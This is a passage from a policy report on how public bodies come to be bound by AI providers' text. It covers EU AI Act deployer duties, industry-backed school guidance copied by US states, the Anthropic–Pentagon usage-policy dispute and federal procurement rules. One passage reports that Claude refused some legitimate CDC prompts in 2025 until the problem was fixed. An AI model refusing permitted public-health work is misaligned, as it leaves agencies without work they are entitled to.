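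The safeguard works only if somebody notices the problem. Deployers must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", and a town that checks only what the instructions list may miss a fault the provider didn't foresee. A benefits office could check whether recent widows, for example, are being wrongly refused, but only if someone on its staff thinks to do so.

Article 27, as quoted on activeMind.legal's *Article 27* page, also requires public bodies to write their own assessment of an Annex III system's effect on fundamental rights before they deploy it, except in critical infrastructure. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, the contents include how often and for how long the body will use the system, whom it will affect, the specific risks, and what the body will do if harm occurs. The body must keep the assessment up to date.

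This is the town's best opportunity to add local knowledge that no provider has. Yet much of the material comes from the provider. The town describes its processes in line with the provider's intended purpose, draws on the provider's information about risks, and sets out oversight according to the provider's instructions. The AI Office is to supply a questionnaire template, which should help small authorities but could also encourage them to copy their answers from the provider's manual.

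*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so member states can require more rigorous scrutiny before deployment, but that the Act fully harmonises providers' duties. If that is right, a national government could require towns to examine a system more closely but could not require the provider to write fuller instructions.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

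A public body that departs from the provider's instructions may take on the provider's legal obligations. Article 25, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, treats a deployer as the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

A welfare department that sets up a general chatbot to rank benefit claims would probably fall under the last of these rules. It would take on all of a provider's duties, including technical documentation and conformity assessment, and would have to write instructions for its own caseworkers. The original provider must normally help with documents and technical access, but not if it has "clearly specified" that customers may not change its system into a high-risk one. A usage policy could contain such a statement. OpenAI's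 2025 rule on human review of high-stakes decisions arguably does not qualify, because a system can have human review and still be high-risk.

Few small authorities could do a provider's work, so Article 25 gives them a strong reason to stay within the purpose the vendor chose.

### A town's benefits system changes mid-contract

Suppose a town signs a four-year contract in January 2028 for a system that screens applications for housing support and flags some for extra checks. The provider's instructions allow the system to be used for all adult applicants. In June 2029 the provider revises the instructions to prohibit using the system for self-employed people and to require a caseworker to review every flag. The town receives 6,000 applications a year, 900 of them from self-employed people.

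Article 26(1) doesn't specify which version binds the town. It refers to the instructions "accompanying" the system, with no date and no mention of later amendments, so it isn't clearly a static or a dynamic reference. The town could argue that the 2028 text accompanied the system it bought. The provider could answer that the Act requires correct instructions, which must mean current ones.

The town's obligations depend on why the provider changed the instructions. If the provider found that the system wrongly flags self-employed people, the town now has reason to believe that following the old instructions may cause harm. Article 26(5) would then require the town to stop using the system in the old way, whichever version is formally binding. The provider must correct a system that breaks the Act's requirements and inform deployers.

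If the provider instead narrowed its instructions because it wants to sell a separate product for self-employed applicants, the town has a much stronger case. Sales materials count towards the intended purpose, and a 2028 brochure that promised to cover all adults would support the town's reading. The town may have trouble finding out the real reason, since the Act doesn't expressly require a provider to explain the change.

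A software update would strengthen the provider's position, because the new instructions would accompany the new software. If the provider hosts the system, the town may be unable to refuse the update. The town could check whether the original instructions listed the change as planned in advance, but the Act doesn't give it a right to keep the old version.

If each self-employed application takes 40 minutes by hand, the town needs another 600 hours of work a year, about a third of a full-time post, plus the time to review flags. The Act contains no rule on who pays for this, so it depends on the contract and on national contract and procurement law. A well-drafted contract would give the town notice of changes, and a lower price or the right to end the contract if the provider narrows the purpose. Article 25 lets the AI Office publish model contract terms, but only for contracts between providers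 and their suppliers.

An applicant whom the town wrongly refuses would normally challenge the town, since it made the decision. The AI Act creates no right to compensation from the town or the provider, and the Commission has withdrawn its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability. New EU product liability rules start to apply to software on 9 December 2026, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not a refused benefit. Whether the town can recover its losses from the provider again depends on the contract and national law.

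Regulators would assess each party against its own duties. If the 2028 instructions concealed a known weakness, the provider broke the Act's requirements. If the town kept screening self-employed applicants after a safety warning, it probably broke Article 26. The town would probably not become the provider just by continuing that screening, because the change-of-purpose rule covers only systems that were not already high-risk. Hiring a contractor to retrain the system for self-employed applicants could make the town the provider, because the retraining could count as a substantial modification.

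### Whether residents can read the instructions

Residents should be able to read this system's instructions for free, which American readers of incorporated standards often could not do. Annex VIII of the Act requires the provider to put electronic instructions for use in the EU database, and Article 71 makes most of the database public. The town's own entry must include a summary of its fundamental rights assessment.

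Residents have less access to instructions in areas where they may have more to fear. Providers do not upload instructions for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control, and the entries for those systems are in a non-public part of the database. Critical infrastructure systems are listed in national registers rather than in the database. The duty to register systems in the database also doesn't cover Annex I products, so a patient could not use the database to look up the instructions for AI in a medical device.

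Providers must keep their entries up to date, but the Act doesn't expressly require the database to display earlier versions. Someone the town refused in 2028 might look up the instructions in 2030 and find only the narrower text of June 2029. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, but they keep it for the authorities. A town could avoid the problem by saving every version with the date it arrived.

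### Penalties

Breaking most duties under the Act, including those in Article 26, can bring a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The maximum is normally the higher figure, but it is the lower one for small and medium-sized companies, which probably include many vendors of municipal software. Article 27, which requires the fundamental rights assessment, is not on the list of duties that carry this fine, so penalties for skipping the assessment depend on national law.

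Public bodies might not face fines. Under Article 99(8), printed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, each member state decides to what extent its authorities can fine public bodies. If two towns in different member states ignored the same instructions, only one might be fined.

Residents have some ways to hold a town to account themselves. Anyone who believes that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. If a decision based on an Annex III system significantly affects a person, that person can usually demand that the deployer explain the system's role in it. As the deployer, the town has to give this explanation, although it may know little about how the system works beyond what is in the provider's instructions.

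## Industry-backed text in US state guidance on AI in schools

In August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Oregon published what seems to have been the first state guidance on AI in schools. By the end of August 2026, 35 states and Puerto Rico had guidance. Of these 36 documents, 28 cited an outside group, TeachAI, and at least three states had based theirs partly on its text.

TeachAI is an industry-backed coalition, not an AI developer. A school that follows its text is following general guidance on AI tools, whereas the AI Act will require a European town to follow a company's instructions for that company's own product. The case still belongs here because an outside group with its own interests wrote text that states later published as official advice.

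### Who is behind TeachAI

Five organisations lead the TeachAI coalition, according to its *AI Guidance for Schools Toolkit* (2025): Code.org, which promotes computer science teaching; ETS, which runs standardised tests; Khan Academy, which offers online lessons; the International Society for Technology in Education; and the World Economic Forum. More than 100 organisations, governments and individuals advise them. TeachAI's description of itself doesn't name these advisers or any funders, so a school board would have to look elsewhere to learn which AI developers had input.

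The coalition's visible ties to industry are through its members. Drawing on the journalist Natasha Singer's book *Coding Kids*, Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) describe Code.org in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* as one of the organisations that big technology companies fund. Code.org's chief academic officer leads TeachAI, and three of the first toolkit's ten authors worked at Code.org when it was published in 2023. Khan Academy launched an AI tutor built on an OpenAI model that year, so it has a product to sell to schools that read the guidance. The toolkit also recommends a readiness checklist that two school associations produced with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. However, it lists none of its ten authors as working for an AI developer.

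TeachAI gives the toolkit away under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it for non-commercial purposes, if they give credit and share any adaptations on the same terms. It also tells readers that the toolkit's examples are "not meant to be copied verbatim".

### What the states have in common

Memon and colleagues, at the University of Washington, collected the latest guidance from each state and Puerto Rico, totalling 1,539 pages. Two of them separately answered 30 questions about every document, most of them yes-or-no, such as whether it explains how to evaluate vendors. Their answers matched 86 per cent of the time, and they settled the rest by discussion. The researchers then checked the answers with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5. Its answers differed from theirs in 145 of 1,080 cases, and they accepted 60 of its corrections.

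The study traced where the guidance came from by searching it for links and for the names of organisations and laws, and found 328 distinct sources. TeachAI and the US Department of Education were each cited in 28 documents, second only to FERPA, the federal law on student records, which was cited in 29. A single link or mention counts as a citation, so TeachAI's 28 may include documents that only list it as further reading.

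The states shared a small core of sources, but two-thirds of the 328 sources appear in only one document. Counting each source once for each state that cited it gives 898 citations. Companies and consultancies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, account for 58 of these, and non-profits, advocacy groups and unions account for 224. Any industry influence through citations therefore probably came more from non-profits than directly from companies.

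Of the 491 named contributors whose employer the documents state, 71 per cent work for schools or state education departments and 8 per cent for non-profits. Students contributed in five states. No state names parents as contributors, although 83 per cent of the documents address families or mention them as stakeholders. Fourteen documents list no contributors, so parents may have helped without being named. TeachAI worked with the National Parents Union, a parents' group, on its sample letter to families.

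The study also found that 72 per cent of the documents have no version history, and the researchers sometimes couldn't tell when a state had issued or changed its guidance. A parent who disputes a school's decision from 2025 may be unable to find out what the state advised at the time.

Memon co-wrote Washington state's guidance, one of the documents other states cite most. Memon therefore has inside knowledge, but also a stake in how the study portrays this kind of work.

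### What copied text can prove

Memon and colleagues also compared the documents' wording directly and found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 nearly identical sentences. To identify the nearly identical sentences, they used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then matched sentences whose lists had a similarity of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

The first figure can make the copying seem more extensive than it is, because the phrases overlap. A copied passage of *n* words contains *n* − 9 ten-word phrases, so a 100-word paragraph yields 91. About 70 such paragraphs would produce the whole total, or fewer if the researchers counted a paragraph again for each pair of documents that shares it. Still, two writers rarely write the same ten words in a row by chance. Usually one has copied the other or both have copied a third text, which may be just the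 standard description of a federal law.

A shared footnote is one of the best pieces of evidence for who copied whom, which the counts don't show. TeachAI's *Sample Guidance*, the part of the toolkit that schools can adapt as their own, describes generative AI as tools that produce new content from patterns in their training data, and cites the 25 September 2023 version of ChatGPT as its source. Nearly the same description, with the same footnote, appears in the Utah State Board of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Framework for Utah P-12 Education* (2026) and the West Virginia Department of Education's *Guidance, Considerations, and Intentions for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Officials in two states are unlikely to have picked the same dated version of a chatbot independently.

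Because of the footnote, two states' official explanations of generative AI cite the output of a developer's product. The explanation is harmless and roughly right, but the citation may be the closest a developer's own text came to entering the guidance.

Both states credit TeachAI. West Virginia's education department describes itself as a participant in TeachAI's work and says it adapted the text under the licence. Memon and colleagues report that Wyoming used the template word for word. The Wyoming Department of Education's *Guidance for Wyoming School Districts on Developing Artificial Intelligence Use Policy* (2024) reproduces whole paragraphs and many discussion questions from the toolkit, but it also adapts the wording of the principles and adds material from other sources.

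Shared wording doesn't show why an official chose it or who benefits from it. Influence can also leave no shared wording, for example when it comes through a conversation at a conference. Some passages that suit parts of the industry seem to have another origin. West Virginia's guidance describes the risk of human extinction from AI as overstated, and attributes some claims about that risk to "competing financial interests" that want to limit open-source competition. TeachAI's sample guidance has no similar passage.

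Copying can also make agreement look broader than it is. TeachAI's *Guidance for AI in Education* reviews official guidance, including what US states had issued by January 2025, and identifies common themes. It refers readers who want to write their own guidance to TeachAI's own toolkit. Some of those themes are probably common partly because states had already copied the toolkit.

### Utah's version of the template

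Utah's framework of February 2026 follows TeachAI's sample guidance almost section by section, and long stretches are identical. A few provisions differ:

| Subject | TeachAI's sample | Utah State Board of Education's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Checking AI tools | Schools will evaluate tools for compliance with policies and law, and tools must detail how they use personal information | Same wording |
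| Confidential data | Staff and students may not enter it into unauthorised tools | Same, but extended to contracted vendors and other third parties |
| Monitoring classrooms | No use of AI to monitor classrooms for accountability, for example by tracking teachers' movements | Use of AI must follow state and federal privacy laws |
| Pupils' messages | No provision | AI could scan messages on school accounts for signs of distress and alert staff |
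| Detecting AI-written work | Teachers will not use detection tools | Teachers should use AI plagiarism checkers with caution, alongside other methods |

Utah may have removed the ban on monitoring classrooms, or copied an edition of the toolkit that didn't have one. Its framework still credits the 2023 toolkit, which the board consulted in January 2024, but TeachAI revised the toolkit in 2025. The framework gives its last update as 4 February 2006, evidently a slip for 2026, so the date is little help in identifying which edition Utah used.

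The shared text contains little about vendors. It promises that schools will evaluate AI tools but doesn't specify who will do this, what evidence a vendor must supply or what happens if a tool fails. The sample ends with links for schools that want to buy AI ethically, one of which leads to principles from the education technology industry.

Other parts of the toolkit are more demanding. TeachAI suggests asking whether contracts require software providers to disclose any use of AI and get the district's approval first, a question Wyoming copied. It also suggests using the federal government's four tiers of evidence for school programmes to assess products, and advises schools not to base decisions on "vendor defaults alone". Little of this is in the sample guidance, which is the part a hurried department is most likely to copy.

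States can add guidance that the template lacks. Memon and colleagues found that Montana, Michigan and North Carolina provide scoring guides for evaluating vendors, and that Rhode Island advises districts to set a maximum price in AI contracts. But only a third of the documents give guidance directly to IT staff, who would probably do much of the work of evaluating vendors.

### From advice to legal duty

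State guidance is optional, although schools may treat it as binding in practice. Legislatures have begun to require districts to have AI policies. Tennessee did so in 2024 and Ohio followed, though the Ohio Revised Code sets no minimum content for a district's own policy. In *Ohio's July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline*, the law firm KJK (2026) warned that adopting the state's model policy would make a district compliant but not, by itself, safe. The firm considered the gap between compliance and safety widest in special education.

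In Florida, the duty would come from a regulator, the State Board of Education. Its *Approval of Amendment to Rule 6A-1.0957, Internet Safety Policy* (2026), which was on the agenda for a vote on 16 September, would make every district and charter school board add AI to its internet safety policy. The proposed text, in the Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy*, would require these policies to protect pupils, parents and teaching staff from "unlawful, deceptive, unsafe, or unauthorized uses" of AI. News From The States reported that the rule would probably not need the legislature's approval. Neither Florida nor Tennessee is among the 35 states with guidance in the study, so a state can impose a duty without first issuing advice.

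Utah has gone further than Ohio. Under the Utah Code's *Model artificial intelligence use policy* (2026), in force since 1 July, the state board must publish a model policy and every district must adopt a policy based on it. If a district does not, the model becomes its policy. The board's draft, the *Utah Instructional Technology and Artificial Intelligence Model Policy and Implementation Resource*, gives districts until 1 July 2027 to adopt a policy and lets them use the model as written.

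Utah is therefore a good place to check whether TeachAI's text has become law, and it mostly hasn't. The legislature listed what the model policy must contain, and the draft's AI clauses follow that list instead of TeachAI's wording. Under the draft, teachers may use only district-approved AI tools. Generative AI may not grade work independently or decide a pupil's placement, discipline, academic progress or eligibility for a programme. Schools must notify parents in writing when they use generative AI for teaching or assessment. The draft also bans biometric surveillance and psychological profiling, which is stricter than the framework's general instruction to follow privacy law.

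The process is also more open, because a district must hold a public meeting and allow comments before it adopts the policy, which gives parents a formal chance to object. The draft requires evidence that classroom technology has educational value, but the vendor could supply that evidence. The statute lets districts write their own guidance or frameworks to inform their policies, so TeachAI's text may still affect how teachers apply the new rules.

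Utah's state board has a more direct connection to an AI developer. Utah Policy's *USBE adopts Gemini for Education to enhance student learning and teacher support* describes the board's partnership with Google to offer schools Gemini AI tools from the 2026–27 school year. The offer covers about 680,000 pupils and 28,000 teachers, and each district decides whether to accept it. The board is also writing the model rules for approving AI tools, including the ones it is offering. A small district could easily take the offer as a sign that the state has already vetted them.

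### Why a state would borrow

Memon and colleagues describe the agencies as working under "severe time and resource constraints" and don't accuse any state of misconduct. Pupils and teachers were already using chatbots when most departments started writing guidance, and a free toolkit by people who know schools was a sensible place to begin. States had relied on outside help before, often turning to for-profit organisations for remote learning tools during the pandemic.

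Much of the shared content is also hard to object to. Data privacy and academic integrity each appear in 97 per cent of the documents. A reminder to obey FERPA does little to benefit technology companies, and the study suggests that privacy is so common because states could easily cite existing laws.

This defence is weaker for the judgements that accompany the legal material. TeachAI calls attempts to enforce broad bans on AI "a futile effort" that widens the gap between pupils who have their own devices and those who depend on the school's. Wyoming states in its guidance that generative AI is not "something that can plausibly be avoided". Utah warns in its guidance that banning AI outright would hold back skills that pupils will need at work. Neither state used TeachAI's words here, so both may have reached this view independently. But the view is contestable, and it suits companies that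 want to sell AI to schools.

The study found similar enthusiasm elsewhere. Personalised learning and preparing pupils for work each appear in 86 per cent of the documents, which usually don't define personalised learning clearly or give evidence that AI delivers it. Fewer than half of the documents discuss funding.

Borrowing may also have led states to pay less attention to local needs. The states that discuss rural or underserved districts have a median rural population of 16.6 per cent, compared with 28.1 per cent for those that don't. One would expect the reverse if states wrote for their own pupils, though with only 36 documents the difference could be chance. States that discuss tribal or Indigenous communities do have much higher Native enrolment. The researchers think that relying heavily on a few national organisations could make guidance reflect local differences less, but they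 didn't test whether borrowing caused the pattern.

### Moratoriums and rival templates

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the country, New York City and Los Angeles, adopted moratoriums on AI. Both had previously let students use generative AI and changed course after local campaigns, according to the Parabola Center's *Student-First AI Policy*, which favours such pauses. The moratoriums show that a large district can decide to keep AI out of the classroom, which some state guidance had treated as unrealistic. They don't resolve TeachAI's objection that pupils with their own phones will use AI anyway.

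The Parabola Center, a legal non-profit, wrote its model policy with Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, and the Critical Internet Studies Institute. Like TeachAI's sample, it is a template for school systems, but under it a district would let pupils use an AI tool only if independent evidence showed that the tool met standards for safety, privacy and effectiveness. The Parabola Center also encourages residents to ask whether their district has made its vendor contracts public.

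These authors also have positions on AI in schools. In April 2026 Fairplay published a statement, signed by more than 250 experts and organisations, calling for a five-year pause on generative AI for pupils. The Parabola Center presents its vetting policy as the long-term next step and acknowledges that the standards are high. If few products have independent evidence behind them, the policy could work much like a ban. A board that adopts it should know that some of its authors might welcome this.

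The Massachusetts Teachers Association and the state branch of the American Federation of Teachers, both unions, advised on the policy. Unions know how classrooms work, but they also have members' jobs to protect. Teachers' unions aren't uniformly opposed to the industry or to TeachAI. The national American Federation of Teachers has an agreement with Microsoft, which the Parabola Center suggests comparing with districts' contracts. TeachAI's toolkit recommends the national union's guidelines on classroom technology.

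A demanding policy also requires someone to judge the evidence, which is harder for a small district than for New York. And vendors can make it harder to refuse AI. Memon and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report from November 2026 that Google will turn off its search engine for schools that want to block AI entirely.

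## Developers' usage policies in US government contracts

The states that copied TeachAI's text could edit it first, but a public body that wants an AI product usually has to accept the developer's usage policy with it. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, refused to accept two limits that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had placed on military use. The case is close to this report's central one because the developer wrote the text itself and relied on contracts to bind a public body, although the Pentagon, unlike a small county, had the power to resist.

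### How a usage policy binds a public customer

A usage policy binds only once someone agrees to it, but that need not be the public body whose staff use the product. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), those companies had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for military work. Military staff therefore worked within limits agreed between two private companies. A town that buys permit software built on another company's model could be in the same position without knowing it.

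Developers often keep the right to change a standard policy without asking customers, as OpenAI does. A developer can enforce the policy by suspending or ending the service, or by building limits into the model so that it refuses some requests.

The commercial version of Claude has both kinds of limit. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways and adds safeguards that detect activity it considers harmful and sometimes intervene. The training and safeguards can stop a user who hasn't broken the contract. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. A county health department with the same problem might wait longer for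 help.

Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the system couldn't intervene. The court called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model, so it might never have learned of a breach.

### Who decides when a policy changes

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses. The version published that day dropped the phrase but kept a ban on using the service to develop or use weapons. OpenAI made that change on its own, without a vote by any legislature, as it did when it tightened its law enforcement rule in November 2026.

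Anthropic changed its military terms through negotiation. By January 2026, its policy for the Pentagon's platform partners had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. In talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic then agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

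A customer as large as the Pentagon could therefore get most of a usage policy rewritten. The public can't rely much on such a policy, because the company and its customer can agree to remove a limit without asking the people it protects.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn they began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

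From December 2025 to March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

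The distrust grew when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael as writing that the executive's questioning "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

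On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat the company as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

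In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the terms. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

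Michael kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter of designation, he emailed Amodei a draft with the comment "I think we are very close here". Anthropic sued five days later.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to go to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. A provision from 2010 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader. The appeals court read it as covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to stop it from working.

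Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard the case under the 2010 provision. She suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements. In his memorandum, Michael had attributed the rising risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

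The case under the 2018 act went to the D.C. Circuit. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference in military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

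Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety. The Pentagon gave no advance notice, but the majority considered any error harmless because Anthropic was able to respond later and Hegseth refused to reconsider. Judge Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" as requiring deception or subversion. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

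The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower provision, so the rulings conflict less on the law than they appear to. They conflict on motive, because Lin concluded that the government would not have acted as it did over the contract terms alone.

The judges also approached version drift differently. Lin considered the copy of Claude the Pentagon already had, which Anthropic could not change. The D.C. Circuit considered the copies that would replace it, which Anthropic would train, and observed that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Both points are sound. A public body can protect itself from a developer's later decisions by keeping an old model, but that model will fall behind newer ones.

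On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) raises a similar concern on behalf of its member technology companies. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would grant it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar the model's use in defence work, as Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

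### Should the government or the supplier decide?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

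Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting gives this argument some support. He says Anthropic's leaders told Pentagon officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in operational decisions. But if Michael's account is right, a commander facing an unexpected situation might have to wait for a company's permission, which few governments would accept.

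This is a good reason to turn down Anthropic's contract but a much weaker reason to punish the company, because the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The bans may not have restricted the Pentagon much either. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the two sides were mostly arguing about who would decide borderline cases.

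Those on Anthropic's side argue from a company's freedom to decline work. They also argue that a supplier's limits can protect people where the law doesn't. In a brief to the D.C. Circuit, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) argue that existing law does not adequately protect people in the United States from AI analysis of the huge datasets that agencies hold. Suppose an agency lawfully buys phone location records and asks a model to profile everyone who attended a protest. If no law forbids the analysis, a contract for "all lawful uses" allows it, while a contract that bans mass surveillance might not.

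In practice, these contract terms offer little protection. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, and the people in the location records would probably have no right to enforce a contract they were not party to. A competitor can also take the work on different terms. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

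Anthropic's two bans also rest on different kinds of knowledge. Whether Claude can reliably select targets is a technical question, and Anthropic has evidence about it that few others have. The Pentagon had good reason to take Anthropic's warning seriously, though it tests models too and could eventually reach its own view. Anthropic has no special authority on how much surveillance Americans should accept, which is a political question. The surveillance ban may still be better than nothing until Congress passes a law, but Anthropic could drop it in its next negotiation.

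### Federal rules on AI suppliers' documents

Civilian agencies buy AI under memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. M-25-22, issued in April 2025, sets minimum requirements for AI purchases. M-26-04, issued that December, adds rules for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It requires that the models be truthful and politically neutral and that vendors supply documents about them.

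According to *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026), vendors must disclose inappropriate uses of their product and supply "model, system, and/or data cards", which summarize how they trained and tested it and what risks they found. They must also give users a way to report outputs that break the memorandum's principles.

Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had lobbied for stronger rules, and her main criticism is that vendors can largely decide how much to reveal. The December memorandum sets no minimum level of detail for the cards. M-25-22 requires independent evaluation of AI systems, but M-26-04 doesn't mention it for language models. User complaints usually go to the vendor, which decides whether to act on them. Most of the big developers already had contracts, which agencies need to change only "to the extent practicable".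 The EU's list of what instructions for use must contain is much more specific.

Some agencies rely on developers for the safeguards as well as the documents. USAi, a federal platform that offers staff several companies' models, has no "guardrails beyond those provided by our model providers", according to a government statement that Hickok quotes. When a developer changes its models' safeguards, the protections on USAi therefore change too.

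The federal government has protected itself better against changes to written terms. In 2018, the General Services Administration, its central purchasing agency, adopted a contract clause for commercial suppliers' agreements. The clause lets a supplier revise its terms alone only if the change isn't material. A change that significantly alters the government's rights or raises its prices needs a contract amendment that both sides sign. A new ban on something an agency already did with the product would presumably count as material. Because the clause covers contract terms, an agency might struggle to apply it to a model that starts refusing certain requests.

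The memorandum's disclosure rule also suggests that an agency can use a developer's guidance without being bound by it. The agency can read a list of inappropriate uses as a warning about where the product is likely to fail, then decide for itself what to forbid. Even while demanding "any lawful use," the Pentagon could take Anthropic's warnings about reliability into account.

### California's agreement with Anthropic

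In June 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, California agreed to use it. *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes the partnership as part of Governor Gavin Newsom's effort to make the state a testing ground for AI in government.

A state that welcomes a developer still has to settle the questions the Pentagon fought over. California and Anthropic have to agree on whether later changes to the usage policy bind state employees and, if not, what happens when a new model comes with new limits. The contract also needs to specify which prevails when the policy and the state's rules differ, for example if California wants to allow a public health use that Anthropic's safeguards block. A state as large as California has a reasonable chance of getting its own terms, as the Pentagon did before the talks broke down.

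### What a small town can bargain for

A small town has very little bargaining power with an AI developer. Anthropic kept its two bans even though it feared that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A developer that refuses the Pentagon under that kind of pressure has no commercial reason to rewrite its policy for a town with 40 employees. The town can decline the contract, which is useful if another product will do the job, but losing the sale would hardly affect the developer.

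Discounted offers can weaken the town's position further. In August 2025 the General Services Administration announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each give federal agencies access to their tools for $1. Hickok reports that xAI, which develops the Grok models, followed in September with an 18-month deal at $0.42 per agency. Edwards (2025) argues in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* that such deals are "about power" rather than price, because agencies will build the tools into their work and come to depend on a few companies.

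Edwards made this argument the same month, before anyone could see the effects. The Pentagon's experience supports her point about dependence, because it allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems even after calling Anthropic a national security risk. Still, a cheap trial can also help a buyer, since staff learn what a tool is good for before the agency pays full price.

If a developer offered the town with 40 employees the same kind of deal, at $1 for the first year and then $25 per employee per month, the second year would cost $12,000. By then the staff would have written templates and procedures around the tool, so the town would have to weigh that price against the cost of retraining everyone. If the developer also tightened its usage policy at renewal, the town would be negotiating when leaving had become most expensive.

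The town would also have had little leverage in the first year, because a customer paying $1 can't offer to spend more in return for better terms. The purchase might be too small to require competing bids or a lawyer's review under the town's rules, in which case the town could accept the usage policy without anyone reading it.

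## Safety frameworks that developers write and governments enforce

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The state's Attorney General can sue developers that don't. The framework governs the developer's own conduct, unlike the rules that a developer writes for its customers, which a town usually has to follow when it buys an AI product.

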